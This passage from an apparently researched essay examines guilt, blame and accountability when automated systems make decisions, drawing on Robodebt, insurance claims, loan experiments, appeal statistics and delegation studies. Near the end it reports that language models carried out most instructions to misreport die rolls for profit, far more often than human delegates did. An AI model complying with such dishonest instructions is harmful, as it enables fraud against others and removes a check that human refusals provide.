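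The social worker Taren Preston gave evidence that senior officers had a saying, "so sad, too bad", for reports of distressed customers. The Shepparton News reported that her caseload doubled after the scheme started and that she also dealt with more distressed staff. Because she saw people who needed help, her evidence does not show what share of the workforce was distressed.

The submissions have a similar weakness. People who had felt comfortable with the work had little reason to write, and by 2023 the scheme was a national disgrace, so former staff had a motive to recall having objected. Some did object at the time, as the 2017 warning confirms. Donnelly, the national secretary of the union that represents many of these employees, quotes a frontline worker who said "we all tried to tell them". A union leader would favour that account, and "all" is probably an exaggeration.

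The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, including genuine consultation with frontline staff on new programmes, better ways for them to give feedback, and more social workers to support both benefit recipients and employees. SBS reports that a later taskforce found that 12 public servants, including two former heads of the department that ran the scheme, had breached their code of conduct. Some employees' sense that their superiors had betrayed them was therefore accurate.

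Robodebt is good evidence that a system's decision does not protect workers from moral injury when they believe the decision is wrong. It is much weaker evidence about workers who trust the system. An adjuster whose software is right on 92% of claims often won't know which refusals are mistaken, and she may be less troubled than a Centrelink employee who expected most of the debts to be inaccurate. The naviHealth employees who objected to ending payment for patients on intravenous antibiotics were more like the Centrelink employee, because they thought they could see the error.

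### What adjusters' reviews show

In 2026 the job-review website Glassdoor published an analysis that many news outlets reported as proof that claims adjusters hate AI. According to Claims Journal, 98% of adjusters' comments about AI between June 2025 and May 2026 were critical, compared with 81% in insurance as a whole and 53% across all jobs. If the relief hypothesis were right about most adjusters, one might expect more of their comments to be favorable.

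Neither Claims Journal nor Carrier Management (2026), another trade publication, gives the number of adjusters' comments behind the 98%. Even with only 50 comments, a true figure below about 90% would probably not produce 98% by chance, so the missing number matters less than who writes reviews and what they choose to mention. People decide whether to post on Glassdoor, so the reviews do not represent the workforce, as Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) notes. The 4,278 reviews mentioned in the same article come from a separate analysis of reviews that discuss AI, written by employees of large US companies, and are not the sample behind the 98%.

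The 98% is also a share of only the comments that mention AI, and an adjuster who finds the software mildly useful may write about her pay and her manager instead. The figure could be the same whether AI angered nearly all adjusters or only a small minority, who mentioned it.

Most of the published complaints are not about conscience. The Glassdoor report attributes the hostility to fear of replacement, pressure to use the tools, and worse work or products. One reviewer wrote that AI had replaced thousands of people. Another described spending 15 to 20 minutes at a time correcting its mistakes. A third had come to doubt the accuracy of some claims work. This is the closest of the three to a moral complaint, but someone can doubt a figure without feeling guilty about it.

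Adjusters have good reason to fear for their jobs. Claims Journal reports that the number of claims adjusters in US payroll data fell by 13,100 over a year. That series stood at 65,700 in September 2023, so it covers far fewer people than the Bureau's count of the whole occupation. Postings for adjusters were 55% below their post-pandemic peak, compared with 36% for the rest of the labour market. In Kate Taylor's *You Know Who Really Hates AI?* (2026), Glassdoor's economist Chris Martin says that reviews become more hostile to AI when workers expect layoffs. Adjusters could therefore write the same reviews even if the software made every claims decision correctly.

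Ahmad Jackson, an adjuster whom Taylor interviewed for WIRED, complained mainly of extra work. His former employer used AI to record new claims, and he and his colleagues had to send many misclassified ones to the right department. He also unknowingly passed on errors from AI summaries to claimants and their lawyers, who were furious with him. He left for another insurer. His experience counts as moral distress only if he felt he had wronged the claimants, which the article does not establish.

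Oder (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and the Quest for Sociological and Political Imagination*, found something similar in interviews at an Austrian call centre. Flawed automated tools increased the agents' emotional labour, the effort of controlling their own feelings to deal properly with customers. An agent can be worn out by callers annoyed at a broken phone menu and still not believe that anyone has done wrong.

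Geoffrey Conrad, an Alabama claims executive, comes closer to a moral objection. His house burned down 25 years ago, before he joined the industry, and he told Taylor that he had needed somebody to make sure his family was safe. He thinks a good adjuster tries to get the policyholder as much money as possible. An adjuster who shares this view will find a wrongful refusal harder to bear than an adjuster who aims to save the insurer money, even if both use the same software.

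### The relief has not been measured

None of this research compares guilt, moral distress or moral injury in the same job with and without an automated decision. The claim that following the system relieves workers is inferred from two others: that a system's involvement makes people feel less responsible, and that people who feel less responsible suffer less. The hotel study is some evidence for the first, as is *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversee a system. Participants who had only one action available felt less responsible than those who could choose among two, four or six, and having more than two made no significant difference. That fits the call-centre agent with a grey refund button, but the researchers asked about responsibility, not guilt.

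For the second step, the study with the closest design is *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026). Participants answered moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several, after seeing advice from a group or an AI model, and completed a standard questionnaire about their emotions before and after. The researchers expected people to feel discomfort when their own choice contradicted the advice, so by their reasoning a machine's recommendation could add strain as well as remove it. But the AI only gave advice, the victims were imaginary, and the questionnaire covers positive and negative feelings in general, with guilt only a small part. Other experimenters have asked people about guilt after they handed a task to a machine, but those people chose to delegate, while an adjuster usually has no say in whether her employer installs the software.

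An insurer that introduces automated refusals one office at a time could test directly whether following the system spares workers moral injury. It could choose the order of offices at random and survey staff before and after each change. The survey would need to ask separately about guilt, anger at the employer and fear of losing the job, and also whether staff thought particular refusals were wrong. Without that last question, researchers could not distinguish adjusters who felt relieved of responsibility from those who had stopped noticing errors.

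The researchers would also have to follow people who leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of an office's 100 adjusters rate their distress at 8 out of 10 and the other 80 rate it at 3, for an average of 4. If 15 of the 20 most distressed resign after the software arrives and nobody else's feelings change, the average among the remaining 85 falls to about 3.3. Managers could take that as proof that the system had eased workers' consciences, although nobody who stayed felt any better. Leaving out people who quit could cause a large error, since 14 of Nielsen and colleagues' 16 participants had already left their employers.

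## Who is blamed and how errors go uncorrected

Other people may hold a worker responsible for a wrong decision, whatever she feels about it. The common view that nobody answers for errors when software decides could mean either that people blame no one or that they blame someone but the error goes uncorrected.

### Sharing responsibility with an AI colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* and found that when something went wrong, an employee working alongside AI took more of the blame. An employee might expect the machine to be blamed instead, because many people distrust AI.

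Participants read about a bank employee who assessed loan applications with a partner. The partner was a colleague for some participants and an AI system for others. An internal investigation then found that the team had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay, but the story did not say which member had caused it. Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (all on the partner) to 100 (all on the employee). In some versions, they imagined being the employee.

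| Mistake | Whose share | With a colleague | With an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | Participant's own | 40.8 | 47.8 |
| Falsified financial details | Another employee's | 51.4 | about 65 |
| Wrong file numbers | Another employee's | 53.8 | 65.0 |
| Unaffordable loans | Participant's own | 48.5 | 58.9 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Participant's own | 45.3 | 55.6 |
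| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | Another employee's | 55.1 | 64.1 |

The employee's share of responsibility was larger with an AI partner in every comparison. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference. Participants gave the employee about as much responsibility for wrong file numbers, which made another team work some overtime, as for falsified details that led to unaffordable loans.

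Nyilasy and colleagues think people assign responsibility to whoever seems free to act differently. In the second experiment, participants compared how much autonomy the two team members had. The employee's score averaged about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was a human colleague. This difference statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI partner raised the employee's share of responsibility. Participants in the fourth experiment thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but that did not explain how they divided responsibility.

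The slider may have produced part of the result. It had only two ends, so participants could not assign any responsibility to the bank that bought the system or the manager who set up the team. Someone who believes that software can't be responsible has to give the employee all 100 points, even if he is no angrier with her than he would be if her partner were human. Participants also disagreed more about the AI teams. In the story about falsified details, their answers were about twice as spread out when the partner was an AI. An average of 65 may therefore combine many people who split responsibility evenly with others who assigned nearly all of it to the employee.

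The researchers did not preregister their predictions, and all four experiments concern hypothetical bank loans. The stories also left out how much freedom the employee had. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that the effect could reverse if people knew that procedures constrained the human. An adjuster who needs an examiner's consent to pay is constrained in this way, but a policyholder who receives her letter has no way of knowing it.

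### Paying to punish

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) used real money rather than slider ratings, which cost participants nothing.

Sixty people first chose between keeping 100 points (worth £4) and giving 40 of them to a carbon-offset charity. Most had already read advice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4, that recommended either the selfish or the generous option. Then 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans, considered every combination of advice and choice. Each evaluator received 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment, with each point spent taking three from the person who chose. For a randomly chosen tenth of the evaluators, one of their punishment decisions took effect.

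Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points punishing someone who chose selfishly without any advice, 4.35 if a person had recommended the selfish option, and 4.33 if the AI had. Following bad advice reduced the punishment by about a fifth, whether the advice came from a person or the AI. Given the sample size, a difference of more than about a third of a point between human and AI advice is unlikely.

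The evaluators also divided responsibility between the decision-maker and the adviser. They held people who followed selfish AI advice slightly more responsible than people who followed selfish human advice, by about two points out of 100, a result the researchers treat as exploratory. It agrees with the loan experiments, but the evaluators again had to split responsibility between two parties. When they could judge the decision-maker alone, through punishment, the difference disappeared. This supports the suspicion that the slider contributed to the loan results.

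The study suggests that "the system recommended it" excuses an insurance worker a little, about as much as "a colleague recommended it". It may understate the effect because its decision-makers kept the money and were free to ignore the advice, whereas an adjuster keeps none of the money from a refused claim and may have to fight her employer to reverse the refusal.

Evaluators were also slightly harsher on people who rejected selfish advice and gave to the charity than on people who gave without reading any advice (2.24 points versus 1.92, when a person had written the advice). The amounts are small, but they suggest that a worker who overrides a harsh recommendation may get little credit for it.

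### Less outrage at the company

Both studies compared an employee or decision-maker with the system they worked with. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues asked what happens to the company when an algorithm replaces the person (*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*).

Eight studies, seven of them registered in advance, examined hiring. In the first, 240 Americans read about either a human resources specialist or an algorithm that rated applicants' CVs from one to five stars and discriminated against women. The story was based on a recruitment tool that Amazon developed and then abandoned. Later studies included a nationally representative British sample and employees of Norwegian technology firms.

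People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, which Bigman and colleagues call the algorithmic outrage deficit. Participants were also less likely to hold the company responsible or find it legally liable. Bigman and colleagues attribute this to motive, since people may suspect a person who marks women down of disliking women, but few suspect software of that. Companies also got less praise when an algorithm, rather than an employee, reduced inequality.

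This explanation may not apply well to insurance. Customers who receive a wrongful refusal usually suspect greed, and they can do so whether the insurer used software or a clerk.

If the deficit does carry over, an insurer that refused claims automatically would face somewhat less anger than one whose staff refused them. Combined with the loan experiments, this would suggest that keeping an employee next to the software gives customers somebody to blame for the software's mistakes. Testing this would mean having participants judge the employee, the software and the company separately for the same refusal, which none of these experiments did.

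### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), written before language models became common, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can bear the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, though an operator who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers instead.

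One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open while a control panel light indicated that it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. The operators were misled about how much water the reactor held and cut back the emergency cooling. They received much of the early blame.

According to Elish, people's ideas about responsibility lag behind changes in control. As a system takes over more of the work, the operator has less influence on the outcome but remains the visible human at the scene. Ahmad Jackson, the adjuster who passed on errors from AI summaries, was in this position when claimants and their lawyers blamed him.

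Elish chose cases in which operators took the blame, so her work cannot show how often this happens. In the loan experiments, participants who knew nothing about who controlled what assumed that the human had more control than the AI, which gives some support to one step in her argument.

### Feeling less responsible while others blame you more

When judging a refusal, the worker knows about the grey button, the weekly target and the examiner's consent, but the customer knows only the name at the bottom of the letter.

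In the fourth loan experiment, participants who imagined working with the AI gave themselves 55.6 points of responsibility, and those who read about an employee called Jo gave Jo 64.1. A similar gap appeared in the all-human teams, so the AI did not cause it, and people commonly judge themselves more leniently than they judge others.

The participants also took more responsibility when their partner was an AI, which seems to contradict the idea that working with software makes people feel less responsible. But the main evidence for that idea, the hotel study, tested limits on discretion, and the loan stories did not mention any. Perhaps working with AI makes people feel more responsible if they believe they are in charge, and less responsible if their employer has told them they are not.

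Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adjuster puts her share of the responsibility for a refused claim at 50 out of 100, and the policyholder puts it at 64. The insurer then takes away her power to pay disputed claims, without its customers knowing. She reasonably lowers her figure to 20, while the policyholder's stays at 64. The change widens the gap from 14 points to 44, though the policyholder is no angrier than before.

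When customers blame an agent for an automated decision, she has reason to be unhappy both because she could not have prevented it and because she cannot easily explain why. If she says "I'm not allowed to change it," she is telling the truth, but it sounds much like an excuse to the caller.

### Where a complaint about a refund goes

Blame alone does not correct errors. A customer can shout at an agent for ten minutes without changing the rule that caused the problem.

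Suppose an online shop allows refunds for 30 days, and the programmer who wrote the rule counted from the order date because it was already in the database. A customer's lamp takes 26 days to arrive and turns out to be broken. She rings five days later, on day 31, and the system blocks the refund. The agent agrees that she should get one but can't do anything about it.

In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), Dan Davies describes how an accountability sink breaks the link that would carry customers' reactions back to someone who could change the decision. He argues that people can be accountable for a decision only to the extent that they can change it. A customer service agent who cannot change a refund rule therefore cannot be accountable for it, however long a customer argues with her. The programmer who can change the rule could be accountable, but customers never speak to him.

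A supervisor who lifts the block may not repair the link, and she records the payment as a "goodwill refund". If the rule wrongly refuses 500 customers a month, 60 of them argue and supervisors refund 40, anyone reviewing the rule would see 40 goodwill refunds. The other 460 customers would have bought their own replacements, and the shop would have no record that anything went wrong.

A company can correct a case without correcting the rule behind it, and vice versa. The supervisor corrected the case, but to correct the rule, somebody would have to notice that the 40 refunds all involved late deliveries.

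Errors can be harder to correct when customers blame the agent for an automated decision. A customer who believes the agent was being difficult complains about the agent. The company may then retrain the agent, who had followed the rule correctly, and leave the rule unchanged.

### When a company points to its software

This can happen without anyone at the shop intending it. *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2019) describes something more deliberate. A person or firm launders its agency when it uses a technology to act and lets the technology make it harder for others to demand an account of the bad results. The term comes from money laundering, because the process hides where the decision came from.

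A second shop might have the same rule, but with a manager who knows about the late deliveries, keeps the rule because it saves money, and tells staff to say that the system does not permit refunds. Agents at both shops read out the same sentence, but only the second shop is laundering its agency. A customer can't tell the two shops apart, and neither could an agent unless she had seen the manager's emails.

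Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that the customer suffers a second wrong beyond losing her money, because the firm has made it difficult to find out who made the decision and on what grounds, which she is entitled to know. A firm could therefore launder its agency even when the decision itself was defensible.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, shows a company trying to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot told a customer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the page it linked to stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought his tickets and applied, and the airline refused.

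He sent the airline a screenshot. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. The airline offered him a $200 coupon but still did not pay him the difference. This was the reverse of what the supervisor did with the goodwill refund, since the airline took steps towards correcting the system but did not put the customer's case right.

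Air Canada argued before the tribunal that the airline could not be liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held the airline responsible for everything on its website and found that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

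The decision does not bind other courts, and the sum was trivial for an airline. The outcome also depended on Moffatt, who happened to keep the screenshot and pursued the matter for over a year. If an agent had given him the same wrong answer by telephone, he might have had no evidence unless the airline released the recording.

A company can also deflect responsibility onto the employee who approved the decision. A rule that a person must review refusals makes this easier if the reviewer has no real chance to disagree. It may be true that a human decided, and it may also be true that the system did, so an outsider would need to see how the two worked together before accepting either explanation.

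### The refusals nobody appeals

Appeals are supposed to correct mistaken refusals by sending them to somebody who can reverse them. Medicare Advantage has unusually good data on how often refusals are appealed, but the figures do not separate refusals that involved software from the rest.

*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, uses insurers' reports to the government. In 2024, insurers refused 4.1 million requests in full or in part, or 7.7% of the total. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals (about 470,000), and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals (about 380,000).

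Insurers therefore reversed about 9.3% of their refusals on appeal and upheld about 2.2%. Nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%, about 3.6 million refusals.

The American Hospital Association's summary, *KFF* (2025), gives 3.2 million refusals for 2023. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of them, and insurers reversed 81.7% of the appealed refusals. Insurers therefore reversed 9.6% of all refusals, and about 2.8 million were not appealed. The rates hardly changed between the two years, but the number of refusals that were not appealed grew by around 800,000.

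The same calculation can't be done for 2025, because insurers had to publish only percentages, and the share of refusals that people appealed was not among them. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12% of standard requests that year and reversed 67% of the refusals appealed to them. The 67% leaves out smaller insurers and urgent requests, so it does not show that insurers reversed fewer refusals than in 2024.

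The rates vary by type of care. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services examined 19 insurers' decisions from June 2024 on care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) gives the findings on skilled nursing facilities, and KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises them together with those for two more intensive kinds of care. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

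| Type of care | Requests refused | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed | Refusals never appealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 88.5% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% | 82% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% | 69% |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% | 64% |

A successful appeal does not undo the delay caused by the first refusal, which KFF reports averaged five to six days for these kinds of care.

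### Why appeals cannot give the error rate

Insurers reversed about four in five of the refusals that people appealed in 2024. This rate covers only appealed refusals, so it doesn't show that four in five of all refusals, or 3.3 million, were wrong. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit over nH Predict make the same unsupported inference when they call a reversal rate an error rate.

People are more likely to appeal when the refusal is plainly wrong, when a doctor will write the letter, and when they are well enough to see the appeal through. The first factor makes appealed refusals more likely to be wrong than the average refusal. The other two have no clear connection with whether the refusal was right, so many people with good cases are missing from the appeal figures.

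The table partly fits this explanation. Among the three kinds of care after hospital, people appealed the largest share of refusals for long-term care hospitals and won the smallest share of those appeals, as one would expect if higher appeal rates bring in weaker cases. But the three services differ in price and in their patients' condition, and the figures for all requests break the pattern, with the lowest appeal rate but only the second-highest success rate.

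A reversal on appeal does not prove that the first reviewer made a mistake. The first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent. The insurer may also want to avoid an outside review. In Medicare Advantage, a refusal that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF points out that an insurer may prefer to reverse the refusal itself, because losing at that second stage would harm the star ratings that the government gives its plans. In the two other programmes that KFF examined for 2025, upheld refusals do not go to an outside reviewer automatically, and the largest insurers reversed 47% and 43% of appealed refusals, compared with 67% in Medicare Advantage.

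The appeal figures alone cannot show how many refusals were wrong. Even if every appeal in 2024 was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all the refusals that were not appealed were correct, to 97.8%, if all of them were wrong.

A better method is to check a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* did this with 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and physicians examined the medical records for some. The reviewers found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

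Two causes were common. Some insurers applied clinical criteria that are not in Medicare's rules, such as requiring an X-ray before a more advanced scan. Others said a file lacked documents when the reviewers found the existing records sufficient. In a separate sample of refused payments, 18% met the rules, and most of these were refused because staff overlooked something or because a system had not been programmed or updated correctly.

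If 13% still applied in 2024, insurers would have wrongly refused about 530,000 requests. They reversed about 380,000 refusals on appeal, so at least 150,000 wrongful refusals would have stood, and more if some of the reversals only reflected late paperwork. This estimate is rough because a sample of 250 leaves several percentage points of uncertainty, and a federal rule that took effect in 2023 restricts the extra clinical criteria that caused some of the errors. However, the estimate does not depend on who decided to appeal.

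Random checks can also reveal patterns that an appeals officer reading one file at a time has no reason to notice. HHS OIG reported in 2026 that insurers and their contractors refused skilled nursing care to 40% of applicants who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11% of everyone else. These insurers' appeals offices reversed 95% of the nursing-facility refusals that reached them, so their files contain the information that the first reviewers most need. The high rate suggests that the first reviewers either do not receive this information or have no incentive to use it.

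### The case for accountability sinks

Keeping complaints away from the people who make decisions has some advantages. An agent who cannot grant refunds gives the same answer to polite customers, angry customers and her own relatives. If she had discretion, she might favour callers who spoke confidently or reminded her of herself.

Being unable to override the software also protects the worker. A caller gains nothing by threatening to have her dismissed, because she has no power to give way, and her employer can't reasonably punish her for a refusal that the software imposed. Junior staff have the least protection against angry customers and managers. If customers really do hold employees who work with AI more responsible, junior staff need some protection from that.

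Removing punishment can also help an organisation find errors. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and other aviation staff since 1976. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The regulator forgoes some penalties but learns about mistakes that pilots would otherwise keep to themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend something similar for staff who work with AI, so that they can report near misses without becoming scapegoats.

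These are good arguments for limiting what an agent can decide and how severely she is punished. A company can adopt both limits without losing the customer's complaint. The online shop could keep the refund button disabled and still send every disputed refusal, with the customer's reason, to the person who maintains the rule. The aviation system removes the punishment and improves the flow of information, which an accountability sink cuts off.

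A rigid first decision only moves the inequality to a later stage, which weakens the argument about equal treatment. Two patients may receive the same mistaken refusal of nursing care from the same insurer. One has a daughter who knows how to file an appeal and will almost certainly win, while the other does not appeal and goes home without the care. Insurers could reduce that difference by using successful appeals to reopen similar refusals that nobody had appealed, though this would cost them money.

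A promise not to punish people who report errors also makes more sense for an agent who misread a file than for a manager who knew that the refund period started on the wrong date and kept it because it saved money. The agent's report gives the company information it did not have, while the manager has nothing to report that would justify the promise.

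## Whether a machine relieves guilt more than a person does

People can distance themselves from harm without a machine, as when a manager sends his deputy to announce redundancies. To show that a machine relieves guilt more than a person does, researchers have to compare handing a decision to a machine with handing the same decision to a person. The hotel email study could not make this comparison because both of its groups believed they were using AI.

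Economists and psychologists have compared machines with people in experiments using small sums of money, often in versions of the dictator game. In its basic form, one player divides a sum between himself and another player who has no say. Some researchers measured how other people treated the first player afterwards, and a few asked him how guilty he felt.

### Shifting blame to another person

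In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A had 20 points to divide, each worth three Swiss francs. A could divide them fairly, with five for each player, or unfairly, with nine each for A and player B and one each for the two receivers. In some sessions A could also pass the choice to B, who then had to choose.

In some sessions, a randomly selected receiver could then give up one point to take as many as seven from the other players. When A passed the choice to B and B chose the unfair split, receivers mostly punished B and punished A very little, although A could have guaranteed a fair split. Three times as many A players delegated when receivers could punish as when they could not, so they evidently delegated partly to avoid punishment.

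Delegating also had a higher expected payoff than choosing the fair split, before any punishment. About 40% of the B players given the choice were unfair, so an A player who delegated could expect 6.6 points, compared with five for the fair split. When people played ten rounds, receivers did not become harsher towards A, and A players delegated more often as the rounds went on.

In another version, A could delegate only to a computerised die, which had the same 40% chance of choosing the unfair split as the human players. Receivers blamed A less than if he had chosen the unfair split himself, but more than if he had delegated to a person. A scoring model has no intentions, like the die, but its answer depends on the case, like a person's, so the result for the die does not settle how much delegating to a model would reduce blame.

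### Letting an algorithm solve the puzzles

Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested in *Hiding Behind Machines* whether an algorithm shields a delegator better than a person does. In 2019 they gave 149 participants at a German university five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each participant then chose whether their own answers or a substitute's would determine another participant's bonus. Some could delegate to another participant and the others to an algorithm, which the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as the participants did. A chart showed the substitutes' error rates, so nobody had a reason to think the algorithm was more or less accurate than a person.

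One randomly chosen puzzle then decided another person's bonus, and the delegator gained nothing from a correct answer. Before learning what had happened, the other person judged the delegator by stating how much they would add to or deduct from the delegator's pay, up to €4 either way, for success and failure and for delegated and undelegated work.

People paid a small reward on average even for failures. Delegators received €0.83 when a human substitute failed, about 10 cents more than the €0.73 they received when they failed themselves, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When an algorithm failed for them, they received €1.30, about 44 cents more than the €0.85 they received for their own failure. After a success, delegating to either substitute did not significantly reduce their reward.

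Feier and colleagues conclude that people can "rid themselves of guilt more easily" by delegating to machines. But the payments in their study measure how someone else judged the delegator, and nobody in the analysis reported feeling less guilty.

The evidence that the algorithm did better than the person is also weaker than it looks. The 44-cent effect is statistically significant and the 10-cent effect is not, but that does not show that the first is reliably larger than the second. A rough calculation from the published figures gives about a one-in-five chance of a gap that large even if the type of substitute made no difference.

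Participants didn't appear to expect a machine to protect them. Delegation was 56% among those offered the algorithm and 46% among those offered a person, a difference that was not significant. People who thought they had done badly on the puzzles were the most likely to delegate.

By contrast, in an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, two of the same researchers, impartial observers rewarded people more for delegating to a human than to a computer, whatever the outcome, according to Kirchkamp and Strobel's *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (2018). The results may differ because these observers, unlike the people who judged the puzzle delegators, had no money at stake.

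### Sharing a selfish choice with a computer

Kirchkamp and Strobel's own experiment comes closer to the question of guilt because they asked the people who made the decision how they felt. In 2016 they recruited 399 participants in Jena, Germany. Some decided alone whether to take €12 and leave €2 for somebody else, or to give both people €10. Others decided with a partner who would receive the same amount as they did, and the unequal option took effect only if both partners chose it.

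Some participants had a human partner, and others had a computer. The computer chose the selfish option as often as people had in earlier sessions, and participants knew this. In the computer version, a third participant received the partner's money but made no decision. The participants who had made a choice rated their guilt and responsibility from 0 to 100 before learning the result.

The researchers expected a computer to give less relief than a human partner, because it cannot bear moral responsibility, but they found no such difference. Participants with a computer partner rated their responsibility for the outcome 2.4 points lower and their guilt 0.9 points higher than participants with a human partner did, but both differences could easily be due to chance. Selfish choices were a little more common with a human partner, but not significantly so.

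These null results do not rule out a moderate effect. Only about 60 people made decisions in each version, and guilt could truly be anywhere from about 10 points lower to 12 points higher with the computer. The researchers also asked everyone to imagine the unequal split taking effect, including people who had voted against it. Those who had voted against it had little to feel guilty about, which may have hidden a difference among those who had chosen selfishly.

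One large difference was that participants with a computer partner felt 18.7 points more responsible for the money that went to the person in the partner's seat. That person had no vote when a computer decided, so it makes sense that participants felt more responsible for the payoff. This is little evidence about whether computers relieve guilt. Strobel and Kirchkamp (2017) reported "a strong treatment effect on perceived responsibility" in a conference version, but the 2018 version and Kirchkamp and Strobel's 2019 journal article report no effect on responsibility or guilt.

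Sharing the decision with another person reduced felt responsibility by 14 points compared with deciding alone. Guilt fell by only five points, which could be due to chance. This bears on the relief hypothesis, which assumes that guilt falls along with felt responsibility. An adjuster whose examiner has to approve every refusal might feel only half responsible and still feel almost as guilty as if she had decided alone.

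### Vague goals and explicit rules

A much-quoted result about AI and dishonesty comes from *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants watched ten die rolls on a screen, reported the numbers, and earned one cent per point reported. Reporting a six every time paid 60 cents, while honest reports paid 35.

In one experiment, 597 people either reported die rolls themselves or had a simple program report them. Some of those who used the program wrote rules for which number it should report for each face of the die. Others chose one of three sets of example reports to train it. A third group set a dial with seven positions from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

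About 95% of people who reported for themselves were honest. The share fell to about 75% among those who wrote rules, 50% among those who chose training data, and 15% among those who set the dial. The researchers had not expected the drop among the rule writers, who had to specify any cheating in numbers.

In a second experiment, 801 participants could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever method they had, and they were honest at almost the same rates as people who had been given no choice. Cheating through the machine was therefore not limited to people who chose to use it.

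These two experiments don't show that a machine relieves guilt more than a person does, because no participant could delegate to a person. The dial may have encouraged cheating because it was vague, but a sales director can also avoid describing what he is asking for by telling his staff to "do whatever it takes to hit the number." The stated reason for concern is that machines can accept vaguer instructions, in more forms, than people usually receive.

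When the researchers compared human and machine delegates directly, much of the difference disappeared. They asked 390 people to write instructions for a person and for a language model. The writers said about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no reliable evidence that they asked machines to cheat more. In a similar experiment with a pretend income tax that went to the Red Cross, people intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%, a small but statistically reliable difference.

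The researchers asked participants about guilt and other moral feelings but found no clear pattern. One of them, Zoe Rahwan, compared delegation to "a buffer that lowers your own moral accountability" in *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. That explanation may be right, but their evidence for it comes from participants' behavior.

Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, tested whether people cheated because they did not know what the dial would do. They let some of their 788 participants see what the program would report at each setting before choosing one. People did explore the settings, but the preview made no significant difference to cheating.

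Relabeling the ends of the dial "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" worked better. The share choosing complete honesty rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing maximum cheating fell from 31% to 20%. The program was the same throughout, so the wording alone made people more honest. This fits Bandura's point about euphemisms for harmful acts.

### Who carries out a dishonest instruction

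The die-roll study also had people and language models carry out the written instructions. The human delegates earned more if their reports matched what the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. But they fully carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions that asked for as much cheating as possible, compared with about 60% to 95% for the language models, depending on the task.

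The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all released in 2023 or 2024, and newer models may behave differently. Adding a warning to the instructions reduced compliance. The most effective warning explicitly prohibited misreporting the die rolls. It worked best at the end of the user's message, where someone who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to put it.

Automation could therefore make employees' consciences matter less even if nobody's feelings change. A manager might make the same dishonest request as before and feel just as guilty, but the machine would carry it out when some employees would have refused.

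### Advice from a machine

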